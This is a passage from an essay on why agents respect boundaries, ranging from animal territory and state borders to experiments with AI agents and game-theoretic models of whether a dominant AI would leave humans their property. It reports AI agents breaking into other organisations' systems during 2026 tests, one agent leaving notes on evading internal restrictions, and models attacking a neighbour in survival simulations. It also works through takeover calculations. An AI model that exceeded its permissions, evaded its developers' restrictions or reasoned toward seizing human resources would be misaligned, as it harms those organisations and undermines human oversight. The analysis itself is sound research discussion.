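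Anderson's later work gives an explanation of this last kind. According to an Independent Institute review, he attributed the increase in Indian wars after the Civil War mainly to a standing army that needed someone to fight. The army may also have made fighting cheaper, but that is a separate explanation. The number of settlers and their demand for land were growing too, and a count of treaties and battles by decade can't separate these causes. The count does show that decades of buying land did not commit the stronger side to keep buying it.

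### Borders that follow older lines

New states also need borders, and they seldom draw entirely new ones. Carter and Goemans (2011), in *The Making of the Territorial Order*, collected data on the new international borders created in the twentieth century by secession, partition or the use of force. They expected states to choose previous administrative frontiers, such as provincial boundaries, because an existing line gives negotiators a place to stop, as the river did for Schelling's commanders. They also expected such a line to help people on both sides coordinate, over the long term, on where each government's authority ends.

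The data supported this. The new borders tended to follow old administrative lines rather than the lines that nationalism or military defence would have favoured. Borders that followed the old lines also had fewer territorial disputes afterwards. In later work, the same researchers found that these borders became stable much faster than other new borders.

Comparing administrative boundaries with defensible borders helps separate respect for a line from fear of a fight. If states respected borders only because they were hard to cross, they should have preferred mountains and rivers to administrative boundaries. Many administrative boundaries offer no physical protection, so their advantage more likely comes from what people on each side expect, as with the stream between Friedman's two farmers.

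But states don't choose their borders at random. Two governments on good terms may find it easier both to accept the old provincial line and to avoid quarrelling later, in which case their good relations, rather than the line, would explain the lack of disputes. Negotiators also haven't always followed existing lines. After the First World War, strategic, economic and ethnic considerations influenced the new borders of Europe and the Near East.

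Outsiders may also be part of the reason states respect borders. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out that imperial powers often protected the boundaries of their territories. When the colonies became independent, other countries supported a norm of territorial integrity and the legal principle of *uti possidetis*, under which colonial boundaries stay in place. A new state might then leave its neighbour alone because it feared how the rest of the world would react. The police protect Ann in the same way, and a weak state may depend entirely on this protection.

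Acharya and Lee (2018) explain the European system of territorial states as a kind of cartel. In their model, rulers who stayed out of each other's territory faced less competition in what Acharya and Lee call the "market for governance", and so could keep taxes high. Rulers respected each other's boundaries out of self-interest, at the expense of the people inside them.

A stable border can also shift conflict from between states to within them. *Redemption through Rebellion* (2019) uses maps of where ethnic groups live to trace how international borders have divided them since 1886. Groups split between more states had a higher risk of civil conflict, and so did groups that had lost their unity in the past. Two governments may accept a border that many people living near it do not, and a count of disputes between states would miss the resulting violence.

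### When the owner is much weaker

The cases suggest that old and visible lines last best when neither side can easily override the other. Established great tit neighbours had milder contests than pairs with competing claims to a territory. Armed miners mostly kept to their claims until one group outnumbered the other, and the United States relied more on treaties when settlers had to do their own fighting. None of these studies isolated the effect of strength, so this pattern is an interpretation of the cases.

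Ukraine's border with Russia follows the old line between two Soviet republics, the type of border that Carter and Goemans found most stable, and Russia had formally recognised it. Russia nevertheless seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. One war can't refute a statistical tendency, but this one shows that knowing exactly where a border is may not stop the stronger side from crossing it. Ukraine's resistance then did more to limit Russia's advance than the border had.

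Near-universal agreement that territory should have boundaries is compatible with war over where they run. Goettlich (2025), in *Borders and long term change in international order*, argues that people take modern territoriality so much for granted that they can hardly imagine international order without it. He thinks this is not true of human rights or the laws of war. Even a state that annexes a province usually wants the world to recognise a new border around it.

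The clearest evidence of respect for a boundary would be a party that could gain by taking a weaker neighbour's land, had no reason to fear anyone's reaction, and still stayed out. The removal experiments come closest to isolating ownership, because they give two animals a claim to the same place, but their results mostly suggest differences in motivation. Peaceful borders between large and small states are a poor test of respect. France could easily occupy Monaco, but it would gain little and alarm the rest of Europe, so its restraint doesn't show what it would do if it stood to gain and nobody else could object.

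## How AI agents behave at boundaries

Researchers can't test whether France would respect Monaco's border if nothing restrained it, but they can run this kind of experiment on artificial agents. They can set each agent's strength, what it gains by taking from a neighbour and whether anyone can retaliate, and then run the same situation many times. Many recent experiments use language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of human writing. Others use reinforcement learning, in which a program acts more or less at random at first and learns from rewards. A language model may favour boundaries only because people have written so much about them, so the two kinds of agent provide different evidence about unfamiliar minds.

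### Matching answers without talking

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models find the same focal points as people. It used 28 multiple-choice questions that economists had already put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, asking each one 90 times with the answers shuffled. The main comparison covered seven models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families.

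When told to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where they tended to choose the structurally central option while people used a wider range of cues. When asked for the option most culturally relevant to humans, the models did as well as people or better on both sets. This suggests that the models have learned human focal points, but it is not evidence that a mind without human culture would share them.

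More reasoning didn't help the agents coordinate. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option on the list, which doesn't help if the other player's list is in a different order. This casts some doubt on the idea that isolated agents would converge if they thought hard enough. However, Critch believes the question about theft has an underlying argument that agents can discover, and these questions had none.

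Aharon and colleagues also tried a version of the game with discs on a nine-by-nine board. Each player assigns every disc to themselves or the other player. If they assign a disc to the same player, that player gets its value. Otherwise, both lose a fifth of its value. A player who wants only points should claim a disc unless the other player is more than about 86% likely to claim it too.

The researchers scored two GPT-oss models against the recorded choices of university students. Both models averaged 28.5 points, but the smaller one left the students an average of 18.8 and the larger one left them 32.0. The larger model's result was close to that of a simple strategy that gives each disc to the nearer player. Telling the larger model to be greedy changed little. It averaged 27.3 and left the students 31.5.

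This is encouraging, since nobody enforced the line between the two sides. But the discs, as in the human versions, had no owners, and a player who contested one was immediately worse off.

### Conventions in groups of models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied what happens when models can learn from one another. They repeatedly paired 24 copies of a model at random and had each copy name one of ten letters. Both copies gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy saw only its own last five rounds, and its prompt didn't mention a wider group.

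Every group settled on a single letter. Groups of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so by the fifteenth population-wide round, and groups of Llama 2 took longer. The letters that tended to win varied by model. In a version with only two letters, groups came to favour one of them even when individual copies of the model started with no preference.

The researchers then added agents that always used the losing letter. Depending on the model and the letter, these agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the group to change the convention, compared with about 25% in an experiment with people. One convention among Llama 3.1 agents collapsed without any dissenters.

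Agents can therefore form a convention without an authority, as Hume's rowers did. But no letter gave any agent an advantage, whereas a fence may suit Ann better than Ben. And if different models settle on different letters, they may not all settle on the same rule about property.

Researchers also dispute whether the models worked anything out. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, described the game to 14 models and asked whether it resembled any theory in social science. Most recognised it as a coordination game and could state that the best move after a match is to repeat it, so the models may have been repeating what researchers have written about such games. Barrie and Törnberg acknowledge that people do this too, since economics students are more likely than others to reach equilibrium in coordination games.

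*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) gives another reason for caution. In its version of the naming game, every agent initially saw the ten names in the same order. When each agent saw them in its own order, seven of eight models still coordinated but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long, and the eighth became unreliable. Much of the original agreement had come from similar agents making the same first guess, as the exact copies in Hofstadter's game would. Ann can't count on an alien to make the same first guess as her. Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists, so a shared order can't explain their result.

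Groups whose members interact over a network may also keep several conventions for some time. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), the median group of language models had three or fewer conventions left within about 200 rounds, but only a minority of groups had settled on a single convention in the early phase.

### Bargaining from a fallback

Bin Tareaf also tested whether models use a secure fallback. In this version of the ultimatum game, the players divide 100 points, and a responder who refuses an offer gets 40 points instead of nothing. A responder who wants the most points should therefore refuse any offer below 40.

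Bin Tareaf gave twelve AI models, acting as responders, a fixed series of offers between 10 and 50. Only one model set its acceptance threshold where its fallback implied it should be, and it was the only one whose training had focused on reasoning. Two others moved their thresholds part of the way, two moved them in the wrong direction, and three never had a threshold. People in bargaining experiments also respond too weakly to their fallbacks, but on average they respond in the right direction. All twelve models could run on a single consumer graphics card, so the result may not apply to much more capable ones.

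A larger model had no trouble defending its fallback in Ali (2026), *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*. Three copies of Qwen3-Next-80B represented three groups. One requested a plan, another made the only offer, and all three voted. A single "no" left every group with its fallback, so nobody could push a group below that level without its representative's consent. The payoffs in one game included these:

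| Plan | Proposer's group | Requesting group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| Requested by the second group | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Offered by the proposer | 77 | 33 | 71 |

The second group's representative voted no, and everyone got the fallback. The proposer ended up with 41 when it could probably have had 57.

In 60 games, the proposer made only 6 offers that benefited everyone, even though its instructions included a reminder that it needed three votes. When it could also see how many groups each plan would benefit, the number rose to 31. Across both versions, the representative whose group would have lost points rejected all 83 harmful offers. The voters could see their own offer and fallback side by side, which made the right choice obvious.

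Ali also had GPT-4.1 play 12 games with conflicting interests, using two sets of messages for each voting rule. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and every one left some group below its fallback. When all three had to agree, only two offers passed, and both benefited everyone. The proposers showed little restraint, so the weakest party's protection came from the veto, which also led to many missed deals.

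Models can look far more considerate when they alone decide how to split the money. According to *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), language models in the dictator game tend towards an even split, which is more than people usually give. Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of the money, while Qwen kept more for itself. Longer background instructions, such as those that DeepSeek and Grok use, made several models more generous. The experiments varied the instructions, the amounts and the units, but not who had earned the money, so they don't show whether a model would leave more with someone who had worked for it, as many people do.

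### Taking what a neighbour has

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put two agents side by side in a simulated world without food. Each agent started with 20 units of energy, used at least one per step, and would die when it ran out. An agent could share energy with its neighbour, or attack to kill the neighbour and take its energy. The prompt described the world and the possible actions but did not include an instruction to survive.

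| Model | Attacked | Attacked when the prompt called it a game | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(The last column gives the results for the standard prompt.)

The averages and spreads imply only about six trials for each model and prompt, so GPT-4o's 83% is probably five attacks in six trials. Still, models trained on broadly similar human writing behaved in opposite ways, and one word in the prompt could change what they did. The agents were also like Grafen's desperate animals, since one that left its neighbour alone would soon die anyway, so the results don't show how the same models would treat a neighbour when they had enough to live on.

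*Artificial Leviathan* (2024) simulates a way out of such conflicts. Its language-model agents can rob one another, resist, or submit to a superior. The researchers count the state of nature as over once every agent answers, directly or indirectly, to a single sovereign. Such a peace would depend more on an enforcer like Buchanan's than on the agents' respect for each other's boundaries.

Reinforcement-learning agents usually aren't trained on writing about property, so they can't be copying human ideas about it, although people design the environments they learn in. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), twelve agents gathered a shared resource that they could exhaust by taking too much. When the researchers gave one agent a beam that could temporarily remove others, it learned to keep them out of one area. It generally maintained a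 healthy stock there and did better than the rest, which mostly failed to manage the resource sustainably. The boundary existed because the other agents couldn't resist the beam, so it looks more like Bush's natural distribution than a convention among equals.

Melting Pot, a collection of test worlds for learning agents, includes several about territory. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes one in which agents claim resources and can attack their neighbours. It explains that a newcomer among aggressive agents often does best by waiting for the others to fight and then invading the empty land. It also predicts that a group that divides resources fairly will do much better against an aggressor if its members still know how to defend themselves. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) adds a world in which five agents start around a new maze each time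 and have to settle their borders without talking. These descriptions cover what the worlds reward rather than what agents learned.

Frequent contact seems to help agents learn to trade. In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), simulated foragers who regularly gathered around a campfire learned to exchange resources. They also learned to punish each other indirectly by interfering with exchanges, which led to something like tolerated theft. Both behaviours were much weaker or absent when the agents had less reason to gather. Agents that rarely meet, let alone civilizations that never do, would not have this help.

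### Agents that entered real systems

In 2026, several AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, disclosed that agents had entered other organisations' systems without permission during training or testing. In the best-known case, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mondaq's *OpenAI's Second Agent Incident Expands The Conversation* dates the intrusion to 11–13 July and reports that it also involved accounts at four other services. On 20 July, OpenAI told Hugging Face that its own test had caused the intrusion.

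*How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026) mentions agents that accessed Australia's Medicare statistics service and a research organisation's non-public data, and an agent that altered someone else's database. *The Tireless Threat* (AI Central, 2026) reports Google's disclosure that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test in May.

On 15 October, India's computer emergency response team warned of similar incidents. According to Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else*, agents belonging to unnamed developers had gone beyond their tasks and read the business records of Indian organisations, including personal information. The organisations learned of this only because the developers told them.

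The agents didn't try to bargain with Hugging Face before breaking in, so the incidents can't show what disagreement point capable agents would accept. They also don't show what agents would choose as a focal point, because an agent might answer "bad" to Critch's question about theft and still break in, just as his hypocritical civilizations might.

The incidents are evidence against the idea that capable agents respect boundaries without being made to. A firewall is one of Critch's examples of a boundary, and these agents crossed the boundaries of organisations that hadn't consented. The agents also had little reason to fear retaliation. Maynard Smith and Parker's condition implies that an intruder that loses nothing by failing should try whenever it has any chance of success.

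Some circumstances weaken the evidence. Testers had asked some of the agents to attack simulated targets, so breaking in was part of the assignment. In Google's case, a fictional target had the same name as a real company, so the incident was partly a failure to mark the boundary. Eurasia Review warns against treating the Indian cases as proof of malicious intent. The disclosures also don't include how many other agents could have entered somebody's system and didn't.

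Cooperation among near-copies could help agents get past boundaries as well as uphold them. Mondaq cites a Reuters report that, during earlier testing, one of the OpenAI agents had left notes for future versions of itself on how to work around the company's internal restrictions.

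## Whether a dominant AI would accept boundaries as the default

The developers of the agents in these incidents could still shut them down. The main doubt about boundaries concerns an AI system that nobody could shut down, that was far stronger than humanity, and whose goals gave it no reason to care about people. It is unclear why such a system would withdraw behind its own boundary when talks failed.

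In the earlier contest over 100, a party whose effort was 99 times as effective as its opponent's netted 98.01 by fighting, and the opponent netted 0.01. An AI with that advantage over humans would gain almost nothing from a truce, because fighting wastes only about 2 of the 100.

Existing boundaries may give the AI much less than such a truce would. If humans hold 50 of the 100, the AI gives up about 48 by respecting their boundary. Respecting the boundary is better for the AI only if humans hold less than 1.99.

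Humans would be safer if they could destroy what the AI wanted. Suppose a fight would destroy 30 of the 100 and the two sides then competed for the other 70 in the same way. The AI would net about 68.6, so it would do better to leave humans alone if they held less than about 31. A commenter on Critch's work similarly thought that human boundaries exist because people can seriously harm anyone who breaks through them, and expected this protection to mean much less between humans and AI.

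### What trade would have to be worth

That model ends with one fight, but an AI that left people alone could go on trading with them. Suppose that seizing what humans have would be worth *G* to the AI and would cost it *c*. It would also end a trade worth *v* to the AI in every later period. If the AI values a payoff in the next period at *d* times the same payoff now, respecting the boundary pays if

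*c* + *dv*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *G*.

The left side adds the cost of the attack to the value of all the trade that the attack would end.

Let *G* be 100, *c* be 1 and *v* be 2. If *d* is 0.95, the left side is 39, so the AI does better by attacking. If *d* is 0.99, the left side is 199, so it does better by keeping the peace. The break-even value of *d* is about 0.98. An AI that expected to be replaced soon would put less weight on future trade, so it would have less reason not to attack.

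If human labour loses its value, *v* falls to zero. The AI then refrains from attacking only if it would lose at least as much from the attack as it would gain, however patient it is.

Patience can even make taking human resources more attractive to the AI, because land and power stations produce income in every period. Suppose these resources would bring the AI 5 in each later period. Then *G* is 95 when *d* is 0.95 and 495 when *d* is 0.99, while the left side is still 39 and 199. A very patient AI would mainly compare what it earns each period by trading with people to what it could earn by using their resources itself.

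Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, makes a similar comparison in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He is answering people who expect comparative advantage to protect humans. Under this principle, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything.

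In his example, Freedonia and Sylvania each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns, and Freedonia makes both faster. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps them for hotdogs, it needs 25 hours and Sylvania needs 45. Trading saves Freedonia an hour, but if having Sylvania's land would save it two, it would gain more by taking the land. The argument from comparative advantage depends on the weaker party continuing to exist, which is the point in dispute.

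Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that an AI would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, and an AI collecting sunlight would have to give up that fraction to leave a gap for us. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 out of $170 billion. Being able to afford it easily doesn't give Arnault a reason to pay.

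This argument holds only if the AI can always use more energy. Yudkowsky thinks companies will keep building ambitious systems because easygoing ones are less profitable. As an early sign, he describes a security test in which OpenAI's o1 model found that its target had failed to start. The model started a new copy of the target and made it print the answer. That is good evidence of persistence at a set task, but a persistent AI could still have goals that require only a limited amount of energy.

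### Promises while power is shifting

*Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) showed that under broad conditions rational states will have some settlement that both prefer to a costly war. One reason they may fight anyway is that they can't commit to keeping it.

Suppose humans and an AI divide 100 in every period. Humans would have an 80% chance of winning a war today, but only a 10% chance from the next period on. The winner takes everything from then on, and fighting reduces humans' payoff by 100. If both sides value each period at 0.9 times the one before, getting the whole 100 forever is worth 1,000.

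Humans can expect 0.8 × 1,000 − 100 = 700 if they attack now. If they wait, the AI can give them at most the whole 100 in this period. After that, it only needs to leave them what they could get by fighting, which is 0.1 × 1,000 − 100 = 0. Waiting is therefore worth at most 100.

Both sides would prefer a deal that gave humans 80 in every period, which would be worth 800 to them. But the AI would have no reason to keep to the deal once it was stronger. In general, the side that is losing power attacks if

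*dp*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *w*(1 − *d*)²,

where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the rising side's chances of winning before and after the shift, and *w* is what a war costs the declining side, measured in periods' worth of the whole stake. Here the left side is 0.61 and the right side is 0.01.

The declining side can attack even if neither side misunderstands the other. Fearon explains that it does so because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. He adds that the rising side may therefore gain by giving up some of its new strength. An AI might accept limits on its hardware for this reason, if humans could check that it kept to them.

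Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that, in the standard models, the rising side prefers peace to starting a war because peace lets its power grow. An AI that was gaining power would have the same reason to respect human boundaries, whatever it meant to do later. People could therefore infer little from its good conduct during that time about how it would behave once it was dominant.

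A large advantage from striking first creates a similar problem. Suppose an AI would win 90% of the time if it attacked first and 40% if humans did, and each side would lose 20 by fighting over resources worth 100. The AI would then need at least 70 to hold back and humans would need at least 40. These add up to 110, so no division satisfies both. Fearon notes that repeated dealings don't help if the victim of a surprise attack may not survive to retaliate.

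According to Powell (2006), the same basic mechanism drives both cases and disputes over things that affect future bargaining power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because the Finns doubted that Stalin would stop there. Computing power could be a concession of this kind, since an AI that received more of it to settle one dispute would be stronger in the next.

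Human governments also face commitment problems with one another. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that these problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Humans might then be fighting one another when they most needed to bargain with AI as a group.

### Legal rights for AIs

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, law professor Salib and philosopher Goldstein (2026) offer a proposal meant to make peace worth more than victory. They start with two sides, humans and AIs of roughly human ability, that must each decide whether to attack. If both attack, each side gets 1,000. If neither does, each gets 3,000. A side that attacks alone gets 5,000 and leaves the other with nothing. Attacking is therefore better for each side, whatever the other does.

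Salib and Goldstein consider giving AIs a right not to be shut down, but doubt it would bring peace. Humans couldn't credibly promise to keep honouring the right as AIs became more capable. The right would also harm humans roughly as much as it benefited AIs, so it would create little that both sides wanted to preserve. A rule that only required each side to stay behind its own boundary would have much the same weakness.

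A contract between humans and AIs not to attack each other wouldn't work, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AIs make ordinary contracts, own property and sue. An AI could invent a vaccine in return for computing time, and if one side broke a small agreement like this, the other could take it to court.

In Salib and Goldstein's example, each trade leaves both parties with 3 instead of 1. A side that attacks alone gains 2,000 more than it would have had in peace without trade, so 1,000 trades, each adding 2, would match the gain from attacking. With one trade per period, the AI would need a *d* of about 0.999. Salib and Goldstein imagine billions of agreements, which would make peace attractive to a much less patient AI.

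Mutual attack would still be an equilibrium, since anyone who expects an attack does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would also help here, by signalling that humans intend to trade.

They accept that none of this would restrain an arbitrarily powerful AI, which could win while losing almost nothing and would have nothing to gain from trade. But they think an AI would have to be very powerful to reach that point. It would need to prevent humans from destroying resources as they lost, the way retreating armies burn their own crops, and it would need to have no work it would rather leave to people.

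The second condition may be easier to meet than they suggest. They concede that trade could lose its value if AIs ran short of something people need to live, such as energy, but reply that a powerful AI might end the shortage by inventing fusion reactors. If Yudkowsky is right, the AI would find a use for both the extra energy and ours.

Rights could also help an AI become that powerful, because it could save its earnings and buy weapons or more intelligence. Salib and Goldstein would make the rights conditional on the AI not using its wealth to increase its ability to harm people. They think that at worst the rights would delay a conflict that would otherwise have happened immediately. But in the example of shifting power, a delay of one period took away most of what humans could have won.

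### Deals based on predicting each other

Others hope that decision theory would lead an AI to share the universe with humans. The AI might reason that humans would release it only if it was the kind of AI that would later do so. If it followed the policy that would have been best to adopt in advance, as updateless decision theory recommends, it might keep its side of this unspoken bargain.

Sceptics reply that humans would have to know whether the AI they were releasing would keep the bargain. Suppose an AI that keeps the bargain gives humans half of everything, and one that breaks it keeps everything. Keeping the bargain is worthwhile for the AI only if humans are at least twice as likely to release an AI that will share as one that won't. If humans can't tell the two apart, an AI gains nothing by sharing. Such an AI might cooperate with a copy of itself, but it would still take advantage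 of someone who cooperated regardless of what it did.

Humans would need less insight into an AI's mind to verify a smaller promise. An AI that gave up only 1% of what it would otherwise keep would do better by sharing if this made humans slightly over 1% more likely to release it. But a very capable AI could examine how people had made the decision to release it and perhaps become nearly certain that they had never checked the relevant part of its mind. And people who understood AI minds well enough to verify a bargain could probably build an AI that wanted to help them without one.

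Acausal norms might not protect the weak either. A dominant AI might find that its choices are linked to those of other powerful agents far away. They could all adopt the rule that the powerful respect one another, which would give none of them a reason to spare a weak neighbour.

### Other AIs, successors and onlookers

There might be several powerful AIs instead of one. They would need a way to settle who owned what, and a rule protecting all existing property would be simple. The weakest AI would have the most reason to defend this rule, because if the others took the humans' property, they might take its property next.

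However, the AIs could respect one another's property and take ours, much as miners in California respected each other's claims while driving out other ethnic groups. Like ethnic differences, the difference between humans and AIs is easy to see, so it could serve as a focal point for excluding people.

Human property would be safer if the AIs couldn't agree on how to divide it. If three equally strong AIs could take property worth 10 from humans, each would get about 3.3. They would do better to leave it alone if each would lose more than that in the resulting quarrel. AIs with some sympathy for human aims might also side with people against the others. Both protections depend on the AIs' power to hurt one another.

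A dominant AI might also expect a stronger one to replace it. It would then have some reason to support a norm of mercy, as Critch suggested. Suppose there is an even chance that a stronger successor will appear and take everything from an AI that has robbed humans. An AI that seizes the whole 100 would then keep 50 on average.

If humans held 2 of 100 units, an AI that spared them would have 98. It would gain overall if its restraint created more than about a 2% chance that the successor would spare it in turn. If humans held 50, the AI would only break even, even if its restraint made the successor certain to spare it. This argument could give an AI reason to leave humans a small share, but not a large one.

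The successor would also need a reason to reward past mercy. It might have one if it expected an even stronger successor, but an AI that thinks it will be the last would not have this reason. A dominant AI might also design its successor itself, or prevent anyone from building one, and would then not need the norm.

Third parties could supply a reward instead. When Ben can make 15 by stealing from Ann, Carol can protect her by paying him more than 15 to stay away, if she can see whether he does. Human governments and other AIs might do the same for a time. Some people imagine that alien civilizations could do so later, if they cared about us and had something the AI wanted.

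Such a buyer might get less than it hoped for, because an AI could scan people's brains, take the planet and keep the scans to sell. This would preserve something of the people without respecting their boundaries.

An AI might also worry that it was in a simulation whose operators would reward kindness. The worry would be reasonable early on, since people do test AI systems in artificial settings and look for good behaviour. It might fade once the AI had more computing power than any plausible test could provide. Also, unknown operators could just as well be rewarding ruthlessness.

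### How small a reason would be enough

An AI would give up so little by sparing Earth that a very small reason to do so would be enough, though it would still need one. If Earth's sunlight is worth 4.5 ten-billionths of everything the AI could have, the AI should leave us the light if taking it carried more than about a one in 2.2 billion chance of losing everything else. An AI that cared about people even slightly, as many humans care about animals, might also give up so small a share without hesitation.

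A dominant AI could also have tiny reasons to harm people. If there were one chance in a billion that people left to themselves would build a rival that destroyed the AI, this would matter more to it than the sunlight it would give up by sparing them. The AI might also harm people while it was still taking control, when sparing them could mean giving up much more.

Keeping people alive is also a much weaker rule than respecting their boundaries. Yudkowsky calculates that powering every human body, at 100 watts each, would take 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth. An AI that cared only about our survival could supply that much power and take the rest of the planet, as people set aside reserves for animals without asking their consent.

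### Losing a fallback without a fight

People could also lose the protection of a boundary without anyone crossing it. Behind her fence, Ann can survive and carry out her plans even if others turn against her, which we might call autonomy. Suppose she gives up growing food and specialises in work that only Ben pays for. Together they now make 110 instead of 100, but without a deal she would make only 5 instead of 30.

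Ben still makes 10 alone, so an even split of the surplus gives Ann 52.50 and Ben 57.50. Before she specialised, she got 60 and he got 40. Specialising raised their total but left her worse off, even though her fence had not moved. The trade that Salib and Goldstein count on to keep the peace could weaken humanity's fallback in the same way, if people came to depend on AIs for food, power and defence.

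The same could happen inside states. Governments now need people to work, pay taxes and serve in armies. If AIs did most of this, governments would depend less on their citizens and might have less reason to listen to them. Laws protecting people's homes and savings could remain in force for years while citizens lost the means to defend those laws.

This bears on the dispute over whether human property would survive advanced AI. Optimists argue that people own land and shares, which could become far more valuable as AI made the economy grow. If the economy became a hundred times larger, 1% of it would equal today's entire economy. Skeptics argue that a share is worth something only while someone enforces the owner's claim, and AIs might end up doing most of the enforcing.

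Under the contest model, an AI's incentive to respect human property seems to depend largely on how much humans claim relative to their strength. At 99 to 1, an AI that fought for everything would net about 98% of it, so it would do slightly better to leave humans their 1%. If humans owned half of everything through shares in AI companies, the AI would gain a great deal by ignoring those shares. Some people have also discussed how humans might divide up ownership of distant galaxies, which would be harder to defend than their homes.
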